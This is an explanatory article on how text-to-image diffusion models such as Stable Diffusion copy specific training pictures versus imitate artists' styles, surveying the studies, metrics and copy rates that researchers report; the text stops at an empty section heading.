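# How text-to-image diffusion models learn artistic styles, and how this differs from copying training images

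## What does it mean for an image generator to remember something?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Well-known early examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures from the web, including a lot of art. Users soon found that putting an artist's name in the prompt often produced a picture that looked like that artist's work.

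Suppose a user types "The Starry Night by Vincent van Gogh" and the model returns the famous painting, with a few details smudged but the cypress and the swirls of the sky where Van Gogh put them. The user then asks for a dog asleep on a kitchen chair, also by Van Gogh. The model returns a picture that neither Van Gogh nor anyone else painted, in choppy strokes of bright, unblended colour.

One matching training image is enough to show that the starry sky picture is in the training data, but no single image can show whose style the dog is in, because a style belongs to a body of work. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) define an artist's style as a set of elements that keep occurring together across many works, even when the works differ a lot.

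Both kinds of output occur. Moayeri's team prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 Van Gogh works and compared each result with the real one. The vast majority were far from duplicates, but his style showed up consistently. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues ran a smaller, similar test on an older version, asking for known paintings by about 20 artists. They could arrange some of the results on a scale, from images that reproduced a painting's content along with its style, like the starry sky, to images that kept only the style, like the dog, with plenty in between.

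### Training and generation

Diffusion models are "nothing more than image denoisers", according to Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, and the training procedure is about as simple as that sounds. The training program takes a picture x, picks a noise level at random, and generates a field of random noise ε of the same size as the picture. Then it blends picture and noise:

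noised picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a depends on the noise level. At a = 1 the picture is unchanged, and at a = 0 there is only noise. The network receives the blend and the noise level and estimates the noise, ε. The program then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to slightly reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, and moves on to the next picture.

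When there is little noise, the network only has to clean up some grain. When there is a lot, hardly anything of the picture is left, and a good estimate has to rest on what pictures of this kind usually look like. Regularities that hundreds of canvases share, such as the way Van Gogh's strokes run, bring the error down. So does the exact layout of one canvas, if that canvas comes up often enough. The training goal makes no distinction between the two. (A denoiser with the lowest possible error on its training pictures would only ever reproduce those pictures; real networks fall short of this.)

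To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, commonly for fifty steps, removing some of the noise at each step. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt. Roughly speaking, a model has memorized a picture when many different starts produce something nearly identical to it.

Stable Diffusion runs the whole process on compressed pictures, a design that Robin Rombach and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to save computing time. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the pictures and turns the result back into pixels at the end. It reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The compression loses some detail, so even a perfectly memorized picture would come out slightly altered, which is one reason to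 look for near-duplicates rather than identical files.

### How the prompt steers the picture

A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The denoiser uses these through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the picture depend on particular words. During training, the denoiser receives each picture with its caption, so it learns to associate "Van Gogh" with a kind of brushwork and "The Starry Night" with one composition.

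In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks that process pictures and captions together. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the Munich research group that led the first release, describes this encoder as fixed, meaning that training the denoiser does not change it. The denoiser therefore has to work with CLIP's existing representation of an artist's name.

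Users can also set how strongly the prompt counts. This setting is the guidance scale. For some of the version 1 models, the developers left out the caption 10% of the time during training, so that the same network could also denoise with no prompt at all. At each step of generation the program then makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

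estimate used = estimate without prompt + s · (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

With s = 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. The example code on the model card uses 7.5. Higher values make the picture match the prompt more closely, but usually make the results somewhat less varied.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A network like CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP's makers trained it to produce similar embeddings for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar ones for a picture and another picture's caption. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains that the distance between two embeddings therefore estimates how unrelated the two items are. Nearly every measurement of copying or imitation relies on this idea, because nobody can compare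 millions of pictures by eye.

Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two of these lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their geometric lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1; (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96; and (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) report in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that the text encoder gives "Thandiwe Newton" and "Thandie Newton", two spellings of one actress's name, embeddings with a similarity of 0.96.

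A similarity score means little unless you know which network produced it. Verma's team found that the best-imitated faces score about 0.5 on a face-recognition network and the best-imitated art styles score 0.76 on a style network, but they attribute the gap to the networks rather than to better imitation of art. What counts as similar also depends on what the network was trained to do, so two networks can give different but correct results for the sleeping dog. One built to find copies should place it far from every training picture, while one built to recognise artists should place it close to Van Gogh's canvases.

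### LAION and the versions of Stable Diffusion

Checking whether a picture is in the training data requires access to that data, which nobody outside the company has for most commercial generators. Stable Diffusion became the standard model to study because its early versions were trained on LAION, a public collection assembled by the German non-profit of the same name.

To build the largest edition, described in *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched an archive of web pages for images with alt-text, the short description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the image. They then used CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

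Each entry in the collection holds an image's web address, the accompanying text, the image's dimensions and a few scores, but not the image itself (LAION, 2023). Some links stop working over time. Verma's team could download only about 74% of the pictures they wanted, so a search can miss the original even when the data is public. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse material in it, and LAION (2024) reissued a cleaned edition with 5.5 billion pairs.

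Verma and colleagues put the number of pictures of Van Gogh's art in the training data at about 213,000. Dividing that by the 1,500 titles that Moayeri's team used gives an average of about 140 pictures per work, and the famous paintings surely have far more. The training data therefore includes both a wide sample of his style and many repeats of single paintings. This makes him a convenient example of both style imitation and copying, but a poor stand-in for a working illustrator with 200 pictures online.

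The studies use several versions of Stable Diffusion, and their results do not carry over automatically from one to the next.

| Version | Text encoder | Training pictures | Examples of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | OpenAI's CLIP | English part of LAION-5B, then a high-resolution subset | Verma and colleagues |
| 1.4 | OpenAI's CLIP | As 1.1, with further rounds on pictures that a program rated as attractive | Somepalli and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues |
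| 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | English part of LAION-5B | Casper and colleagues; Verma and colleagues |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP | A subset of LAION-5B, filtered for looks and against adult content | Moayeri and colleagues (version 2); Verma and colleagues (2.1) |

The biggest change came between versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's November 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, introduces a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed. Users immediately noticed that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular prompt naming a living fantasy illustrator, no longer worked as before. Many suspected that the company had removed artists from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this and attributed the change to the new encoder. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him: "OpenAI had loads of celebrities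 and artists, LAION does not." Fortune (2022) gives the same explanation but also attributes it to Mostaque, so it adds no independent support.

His account is plausible. If the encoder has no useful embedding for an artist's name, the denoiser cannot connect that name to a style, however many of the artist's pictures are in the data. But the company had also changed the training pictures, so the encoder was not the only possible cause. Version 2.1 came out weeks later with the same encoder, more training data and looser filtering. It brought back "many of the old prompts", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company did not specify whether those included artists' names. If they did, the encoder can only have been part of the reason.

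### Are the pictures inside the model?

A trained model's file contains a long list of weights and no folder of pictures. Rough arithmetic shows that the weights could hardly store all the training pictures. Nasr and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 as having 890 million weights and 160 million training pictures. (Somepalli and colleagues count over 2 billion pictures for the first round of training alone.) Even the lower count leaves only between five and six weights per picture, while a compressed picture takes 16,384 numbers.

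This rules out storing every training picture, but not storing some of them. A hundred compressed pictures come to about 1.6 million numbers, less than 0.2% of the number of weights, and Nasr and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to output near-identical copies of some training pictures. No one can point to the weights that "are" those pictures, but prompting the model with the right caption reproduces them. The same researchers mention an active debate among engineers and lawyers over whether such a network "contains" its training data.

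In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, and held that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the two sides had already agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training data, so the judgment is weak evidence on the technical question. The legal question may not be settled either, since Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal the following year.

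### One word for two abilities

People can remember a particular painting or how a painter painted. Researchers use "memorization" almost as freely, with some reason, since a model's abilities to reproduce a picture and to imitate a style come from the same training pictures and are stored in the same weights. Somepalli and colleagues acknowledge that the word has no universally accepted definition. Theorists use it to mean overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does poorly on new data. Privacy researchers may mean only that an outsider can work out that a given picture was in the training set.

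Nasr and colleagues use what they call a "very restricted definition", under which a picture counts as memorized only if someone can get the model to output a near-copy. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognizable Obama, but they did not count the picture as memorized because it did not closely match any training photograph. The sleeping dog would not count either. Somepalli and colleagues looked for objects that appear identically in a training picture. They deliberately excluded style, which they considered too subjective and not normally a matter for intellectual property law, yet the paper by Nasr and colleagues describes their work as mainly about "style copying".

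Verma and colleagues use "memorization" for a specific training picture and "imitation" for a recognisable concept such as a style. They are not fully consistent, though, and describe earlier studies as detecting when outputs "imitate training images".

The confusion over what "memorize" means also matters outside the research literature. An engineer who says that Stable Diffusion rarely memorizes paintings and an illustrator who says that it has memorized her style may both be right, even though they seem to disagree, because the engineer is talking about copying specific images and the illustrator is talking about imitating a style.

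Image memorization is a model's ability to output a near-duplicate of one particular training picture. Style memorization is its learned ability to produce pictures in an artist's recognisable manner, with subjects and compositions that need not come from any one training picture. An output that shows this ability is a style imitation. Partial copies, which repeat one piece of a training picture while the rest varies, fit neither term well. For example, Somepalli and colleagues found that prompts containing the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa from the LAION training data about a fifth of the time.

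## How do researchers tell a copied picture from a copied style?

Researchers test for a copied picture by comparing an output with individual training pictures. To test for a copied style, they compare outputs with many works by one artist, and often with other artists' works too. They disagree about how close a match must be and which parts of a picture must match, so the same output may count as a copy in one study but not in another.

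### Nearly identical pixels

The strictest of the common definitions comes from Nasr and colleagues. They call a training picture x extractable if an efficient procedure that does not start from x can get the model to output a picture y very close to it:

distance(x, y) = √(sum of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / d) ≤ δ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the colour values at the same position in the two pictures, and d is the number of values in a picture. The scale runs from 0, for identical pictures, to 1. The procedure is not allowed to start from x, or a user could upload a picture, get it back and call it memorized.

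For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they set δ at 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. The model's copy of a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from her Wikipedia page was 0.031 from the original. The Obama picture was more than 0.3 from every training picture.

A second version of the definition requires that the picture be extractable and that at most k training pictures be near-duplicates of it. A low k makes the finding more striking, because the model was trained on fewer near-copies of the picture.

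To find possible copies, the team generated 500 pictures from each caption, each from different starting noise. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they predicted that the group was a memorized picture and checked it against the training data. To compare two outputs, they cut each into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between the two pictures' tiles, because with ordinary pixel distance, pictures of different things on the same grey background had come out as similar.

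Plain backgrounds cause trouble for pixel distance in general. In small models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, even a cut-off of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. One sky was 0.06 from its nearest training picture, but about as close to many other skies. A picture that the model really had memorized was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. For these models, Nasr's team therefore used a relative score:

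relative distance = distance to the nearest training picture / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

A score below 1 means that the best match is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest pictures are on average.

Pixel distance can also miss obvious copies. If the model shifts or rescales a picture slightly, its pixels no longer line up with the original's, and the distance rises sharply. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, shows several clear copies that his pixel test missed because the crop was slightly different.

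### The same picture after editing

Somepalli and colleagues looked for objects in generated pictures that appear identically in a training picture, ignoring small differences that data augmentation could explain. Data augmentation is the flipping, cropping and colour shifting that developers apply to training pictures to add variety.

Researchers scored Stable Diffusion's outputs with SSCD, a copy-detection network from Meta. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD to help websites recognise pictures that moderators had already reviewed. The paper counts two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source image. A cropped screenshot of a photograph is therefore a copy of it, but two tourists' photographs of the same church are not copies of each other.

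The training program makes two altered versions of each picture and adjusts the network to give them similar embeddings, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The alterations include flips, crops, colour changes, greyscale conversion, blur, and added text and emoji. In a small share of cases, the program also blends two pictures or pastes a rectangle from one into the other, and the network learns to match the result to both. SSCD's score is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Training teaches the network to disregard colour and fine texture, which make up much of a painter's style, so a low SSCD score is not evidence that a style is absent.

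Somepalli's team looked for copying among outputs that scored above 0.5 against some training picture. This cut-off fits their definition imperfectly, because the definition concerns objects and the score concerns whole pictures. They give the example of an output with a car from one training picture and a tree from another. If distances between embeddings behave like ordinary distances, then

distance(car picture, tree picture) ≤ distance(output, car picture) + distance(output, tree picture)

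The output can be close to both sources only if the sources are close to each other, and these two have nothing in common. The team therefore cut each embedding into chunks, compared the chunks separately and kept the best match. With another network, this method did slightly better than SSCD on average over ten test collections, but the team still used SSCD on Stable Diffusion because it was much faster to run against 12 million pictures.

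The number of copies researchers find can vary greatly depending on whether they use pixel distance or SSCD. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 1,826 prompts that other researchers had linked to 61 memorized pictures. For 39 of the 61 pictures, at least one output scored above 0.5 on SSCD, but only 5 counted as copied under a strict pixel test. Most of the copying preserved the original's layout but not its exact pixels.

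Researchers also differ on how often a model must copy a picture before the picture counts as memorized. Nasr's team required ten matches in 500 outputs, or 2%. The usual SSCD rule requires only one output that scores above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi mostly used the median score of a picture's outputs, which detects typical copying but misses occasional copying. Nine pictures passed the usual rule but not the median test, and for these the median share of outputs scoring above 0.5 was 7%. Most of the nine passed when Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each picture's highest score with the highest scores of pictures that the model had not memorized. Whether to call such pictures memorized is mostly a choice of definition, but copying in 7% of outputs would presumably still matter to a photographer.

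### Partial copies

Webster sorts copies into three kinds. A matching verbatim copies the training picture whose caption was used as the prompt. A retrieval verbatim copies some other training picture, so finding the original requires searching the whole collection. A template verbatim copies a layout that many training pictures share and differs from them only in fixed places.

His example of a template comes from online shops. A flooring seller may photograph one furnished room and publish it with dozens of carpet colours. The model then produces the same room with one carpet or another. An ordinary comparison can miss this because the carpet fills much of the picture, so Webster covers the carpet with a mask:

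template distance = smallest value of ‖mask × (training picture − output)‖²

The mask is 0 where the pictures may differ and 1 elsewhere, so the program compares only the rest of the room. It then takes the smallest value over several similar training pictures and several random starts.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, use a broader category. Their "local memorization" covers any copied region, whatever the cause, and a copy of the whole picture is simply the case where the region fills the frame. They show outputs that repeat the same part of a training picture but fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off, only because the rest of the picture varies. Their own score is

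0 if SSCD is at least 0.5, and otherwise −‖mask × (output − training picture)‖

and they count anything above −50 as a copy. They get the mask from the model's cross-attention. Usually the end of the prompt has little influence on the picture in the last denoising step, but in copied regions its influence stays unusually strong.

Chen's team then tested the scores on outputs they had labelled by hand. They used F1, which falls with missed copies and false alarms and is 1 when there are neither. SSCD alone reached 1.00 on whole copies and 0.94 on partial ones. On partial copies, the masked score reached 0.995, but the same formula without a mask reached 0.991, so nearly all of the improvement came from adding pixel distance.

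None of these measures takes into account what the model copied. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that copying a background palette poses much less risk than copying even a small copyrighted object. They use a segmentation network, which outlines the objects in a picture, to separate foreground from background. Their program first compares the whole pictures, then the foregrounds, then the backgrounds, using a measure of similarity in brightness, contrast and structure. The first comparison that passes determines whether the program labels the output as verbatim, foreground or background memorization. If none passes, it labels the output as not memorized.

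Their argument about harm is convincing, but whether the copied part is foreground or background is only a rough guide to harm. The sofa that Stable Diffusion kept producing for wall-art prompts is background furniture, but it still comes from somebody's photograph. A landscape photographer's picture might be all background, so copying the background could mean copying the whole work.

Di's team also found evidence that the usual cut-offs for SSCD scores are in the wrong place. They labelled 1,500 outputs by hand and scored them with SSCD. A randomly chosen template copy outscored a randomly chosen non-copy about 99% of the time, yet the usual cut-offs classified only 66% of the outputs correctly.

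### Resemblance without copying

An output can also resemble a training picture without being copied from it, because the same caption describes both. If the caption is "red lighthouse at sunset", any competent model will produce something like the picture that goes with it. Majhi and Bagchi tested how misleading this can be, using 2,365 training pictures that the model had not memorized. They generated an output from each picture's caption and checked whether it was closer to that picture than to random ones. This test wrongly flagged 596 of the pictures as memorized.

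A fairer baseline compares each output with the picture paired with its caption, using only pictures the model has not memorized. The median SSCD score in this comparison was 0.052, and only one of the 2,365 outputs scored above 0.5. Researchers had been treating scores above 0.5 as copies without such a baseline. That rule raises few false alarms, at least on this model and these captions, so its main weakness is that it misses some copies.

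A baseline matters even more for partial copies, because small pieces recur by chance. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) makes this point for data built from small components. If the training data already contain most of the valid combinations, a model that has learned only the rules will often produce one of them. Overlap is evidence of memorization only when it exceeds what fair sampling would give.

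The result also depends on whether the test compares outputs with one training picture or a group. Majhi and Bagchi could not confirm any copies when they checked Stable Diffusion 2 prompts against only the pictures paired with their own captions. When they checked each prompt against all the candidate pictures, to allow for shared layouts, they found matches for 189 of 197 prompts. Similarly, Di and colleagues found that 20 outputs from one prompt in version 1.4 could match as many as 17 different training pictures. A template therefore links an output to a group of pictures, as a style does, but the group consists of near-duplicates rather than an artist's varied works.

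### Definitions of style

Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, define style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or artistic movement, such as its colours, brushwork, composition and perspective. They trained a network called CSD to group pictures by style. To score a generated image against an artist's style, they take the cosine similarity between the image's CSD embedding and the average embedding of the artist's paintings. After examining outputs for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

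These cut-offs are a hypothesis. Frochte (2026) points out in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* that nobody had validated them. Frochte also found that for 20 of 89 artists, the artist's works were closer to another artist's works than to each other.

Composition is a difficult item on the list because template copies preserve it too. *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), a study of AI pastiches of contemporary artworks, notes that two works can have similar textures but different compositions, and concludes that any measure of style has to specify which dimension it covers. A score that combines texture and composition could rise because the model has learned an artist's brushwork or because it has copied one painting's layout.

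Moayeri and colleagues define an artist's style as a combination of elements that recur together and distinguish that artist from others. Many painters use wavy lines or bright unblended colour, but the full combination may be unique to Van Gogh. Their test matches each picture in a set to one of 372 artists, and attributes the set to an artist only if at least half of the pictures are matched to that artist. They apply it first to the artist's real works, to check that the artist has a distinctive style to copy, and then to the model's outputs.

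Some artists fail at the first step. The works of Palma il Giovane, for example, differ only marginally from those of other Italian Renaissance painters. He has a style under the CSD paper's definition, because people can identify his work with a movement. Under the stricter definition, he has no style of his own for a model to copy, even if it imitates him perfectly. The stricter definition is better suited to an artist who has to show that a style is hers, though the CSD paper's definition is closer to how people talk about paintings.

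Verma and colleagues count a style as imitated only if it is recognisable in outputs from different prompts, because a single output cannot establish that the model is able to imitate it. For art, they used five prompts, such as "A sketch in the style of X", and generated 200 pictures from each. They worded the prompts differently from the training captions to avoid triggering copies. Only one of the five appeared in LAION's English captions, and it appeared three times.

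This precaution is necessary because a copy can also get a high style score. A near-duplicate of *The Starry Night* is in Van Gogh's style, so it would do well on all three tests. To show that an output is a new picture in his style, researchers need both a high style score and a low copying score.

### A definition based on repeated features

Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr (2023), in *Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, propose a definition that could in principle cover pictures and styles alike. A model has memorized a feature for a given phrase if the feature appears in enough of the outputs:

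number of outputs with the feature / number of outputs ≥ δ / 100

The feature must also occur in the training pictures. The authors leave δ open, since the right value may depend on the application. They then distinguish three types by what the user would expect:

- **Explicit intended memorization:** the prompt names the feature. A request for a picture of Elon Musk produces Elon Musk.
- **Implicit intended memorization:** the prompt does not name the feature, but it belongs to a related topic. "Istanbul" produces mosques with minarets, which appear in about 23% of the training pictures with that word in the caption.
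- **Unintended memorization:** the feature is neither in the prompt nor related to it. "When a man came up with a brilliant idea" produced beards, black-and-white pictures and stray text.

Naseh's team restrict image features mainly to recognisable objects and activities, which leaves out brushwork. Without that restriction, a style that the user requests by name would seem to be explicit intended memorization. When the prompt mentions Van Gogh, for example, choppy strokes appear in nearly every output. The team do not apply the restriction consistently. Their list of unintended features includes "Black and white", and for one model that they had fine-tuned on Midjourney pictures, their list for the Elon Musk prompt includes "High contrast with brush strokes".

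Even if features included brushwork, how often a feature appears would be a poor test of memorization. When a user asks for a dog, nearly every output should contain a dog, and the definition counts this as memorization. The model learned about dogs from its training pictures, but this is ordinary knowledge that isn't about any particular picture or artist. The categories help describe what users expect, but they are much less useful for telling a copy from an imitation.

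### Four pictures, eight tests

Suppose a model produces the following four pictures. All the scores in this example are invented.

The first image is a slightly smudged *Starry Night*, generated from a prompt that gives the painting's title. The second, generated from "a village at noon by Vincent van Gogh", repeats the painting's cypress and village under a daytime sky that changes with every output. The third is Van Gogh's dog asleep on a kitchen chair, and the fourth is a photorealistic picture of a red bus.

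| Invented score | *Starry Night* | Village at noon | Dog | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance to nearest training picture | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Largest group of near-identical outputs in 500 | 180 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest SSCD similarity to a training picture | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Pixel distance within the copied region | 0.07 | 0.05 | No such region | No such region |
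| CSD similarity to Van Gogh's average | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Outputs assigned to Van Gogh, out of 20 | 20 | 17 | 16 | 0 |

With these scores, the definitions give the following results. For the last row, δ is 50%.

| Test | *Starry Night* | Village at noon | Dog | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance up to 0.15, group of at least 10 | Copy | No copy | No copy | No copy |
| SSCD above 0.5 | Copy | No copy | No copy | No copy |
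| Comparison with a mask | Whole copy | Partial copy | No copy | No copy |
| Foreground and background separately | Verbatim | Foreground | Not memorized | Not memorized |
| CSD above 0.8 | Style present | Style present | Style present | Not shown |
| At least half assigned to the artist | Van Gogh | Van Gogh | Van Gogh | Not Van Gogh |
| Recognisable under varied prompts | Unsuitable prompt | Yes, if other prompts agree | Yes, if other prompts agree | No |
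| Feature in at least 50% of outputs | Explicit: stars | Implicit: cypress | Explicit: dog | Explicit: bus |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the village. Its cypress is identical to the one in the training picture, so it meets the written definition from the first study by Somepalli's team, but the changing sky keeps its SSCD score below their cut-off. The three style tests give similar results for the village and the dog, and cannot detect that part of the village is a copy. In the last row, both the bus and the dog count as memorized. If the fourth picture had been an empty blue sky instead of a bus, it might also have passed the plain pixel test.

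The dog has a high style score and a low copy score, as a style imitation should. In simplified form, the two scores are:

copy score = highest similarity between the output and any one training picture

style score = similarity between the output and the average of the artist's works

If researchers remove every version of *The Starry Night* from the comparison set without retraining the model, the first picture's copy score drops sharply because its match is gone. Its style score barely changes because the average still includes hundreds of other Van Goghs. Both of the dog picture's scores stay about the same because it didn't come from any single painting.

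## How often does Stable Diffusion reproduce a particular training picture?

For most prompts, Stable Diffusion rarely reproduces a particular training picture. The two best-known figures come from studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. In one study, about 1.9% of outputs closely resembled some training picture. In the other, researchers prompted the model with the captions of the 350,000 most repeated training pictures and recovered 109 pictures. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will get a copy. Newer models seem to copy less, although nobody appears to have repeated either study on them in full.

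### Captions drawn at random

Somepalli and colleagues worked with 12 million pictures from the training data, a subset that a program had rated as especially attractive and that the developers used in the final rounds of training. They picked 9,000 of these pictures at random, gave their captions to the model, and made one output from each. Then they compared every output with all 12 million pictures, using the copy-detection network SSCD, and kept the highest score. About 170 outputs scored above 0.5:

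170 / 9,000 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

Among these outputs the team saw a lot of copying, sometimes of a whole scene and sometimes only of a background. They did not count how many of the 170 were copies, so 1.9% is only the share that passed a similarity test. Majhi and Bagchi measured a low false-alarm rate for this cut-off, but they compared each output with a single picture. The rate will be higher here because the test uses the best of 12 million scores.

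Every copy was of a picture other than the one whose caption the team had used. Some phrase in the caption seems to have triggered each copy. For instance, the caption "VAN GOGH CAFE TERASSE copy.jpg" led to an output whose closest match was a product picture of a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle of the painting.

The search missed some copies because it covered only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data. For example, the model can reproduce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, but the searched part didn't include that painting. Scaling up the result doesn't give a usable estimate of the total, because if copies were spread evenly over the training data, finding 1.9% in 0.6% of it would imply a total of more than 300%. Either the model copies this subset more than the rest, which is plausible since it came last in training, or the copied pictures have duplicates throughout the data.

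Using LAION captions as prompts may instead make the figure too high. The captions contain stock phrases tied to particular pictures, and users' own prompts may contain fewer of them. Somepalli and colleagues say they could not correct for this because no standard sample of typical prompts exists.

### Going after the most repeated pictures

Nasr and colleagues (usually cited as Carlini et al.) tested the training pictures they expected Stable Diffusion to copy. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among 160 million training pictures and chose the 350,000 most duplicated. They then generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all, and flagged any group of at least 10 near-identical ones.

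Of the flagged pictures, 94 met the strict pixel test against a training picture. The team also checked the 1,000 strongest candidates by eye, which brought the total to 109, or about one in 3,200 captions (0.03%). The paper puts the number added by eye at 13, which would make 107, but *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) also gives the totals as 94 and 109.

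The same team tested Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They tried only the 1,000 most duplicated captions and recovered 23 pictures, or 2.3%. This is over 70 times the rate for Stable Diffusion, but the comparison favors Stable Diffusion because its rate comes from the 350,000 most duplicated captions, a much less extreme selection.

A different test gives better evidence that Imagen copied more than Stable Diffusion did. The team looked for unusual training pictures, those whose CLIP embeddings were far from those of their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual pictures, although each occurred only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual pictures. The team attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set.

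Generating 175 million pictures is expensive, and Webster found a much cheaper way to search. Normally, the first denoising step turns pure noise into a vague blur. For a memorized caption, he noticed, a sharp picture can appear in a single step. So he measured how much one step changes the noise:

confidence score = ‖noise − D(noise, caption)‖²

Here D(noise, caption) is the picture that the network predicts from the noise in a single step. Webster scored the captions of the 2 million most duplicated pictures and kept the top 30,000. For each of these, he made several one-step pictures from different noise and checked whether their edges fell in the same places. He estimates that this second test takes 4 runs of the network per caption, while generating 500 full pictures takes at least 8,000.

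He got 153 copies from version 1 of Stable Diffusion. Of these, 71 were exact copies of the picture that belonged to the caption, 37 were copies of some other training picture, and 45 were template copies, which match a training picture except in a fixed region, such as the carpet. He found roughly as many exact copies as Nasr's team had, and the template copies were a new finding.

Both searches started from LAION's captions, but Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) did not use them in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*. Many online shops that print designs to order use software that pastes each design onto the same template, a stock photograph of a shirt, mug or rug. The team guessed that LAION contained many of these photographs. They collected 108 product phrases from shop websites, combined each with a few plain descriptions such as "Floral" or "Abstract Art",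 and generated about 11,400 pictures with version 1.4. Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one recognisable template, and the team identified 67 templates in total.

### Why the counts do not compare

| Study | Captions or phrases tried | What counted as a copy | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 at random | One output above 0.5 on SSCD, against 12 million pictures | About 170 outputs |
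| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 most duplicated | A repeated output, nearly identical in pixels or by eye | 109 pictures |
| Webster | 30,000, chosen from the 2 million most duplicated | Nearly identical pixels, with or without a mask | 153 copies |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product phrases | A repeated template, partly judged by eye | 67 templates |

The first two rows seem reversed, because random captions produced a copying rate about 60 times higher than captions researchers had chosen as likely to produce copies.

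The results differ mostly because the two teams counted copies differently. SSCD matches images that share a copied layout but differ in details, while the pixel test mostly does not. Somepalli's team counted outputs, so the sofa that Stable Diffusion keeps producing for wall-art prompts could count many times. Nasr's team counted each recovered picture once and ignored any that came up fewer than 10 times in 500.

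The choice of denominator matters just as much, because it can make the same result look alarming or reassuring. Webster's 153 copies are 0.5% of the 30,000 captions he examined closely, but only 0.008% of the 2 million he started with.

The closest thing to a rate for everyday use comes from Yarkoni and colleagues, who searched a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion users. They found their product phrases in 818 of them, or about one in 2,200. They ran 15 of the shortest on version 1.4, and 7 produced a template copy. They also ran 20 short prompts from a collection of Midjourney users' prompts on the same version, and 8 produced copies. Short prompts resemble the team's own phrases most closely, so the share of all 818 that would produce copies is probably lower. Even if all of them did, they would make up less than 0.05% of the collection, not counting prompts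 with other phrases that trigger copies.

### What gets copied

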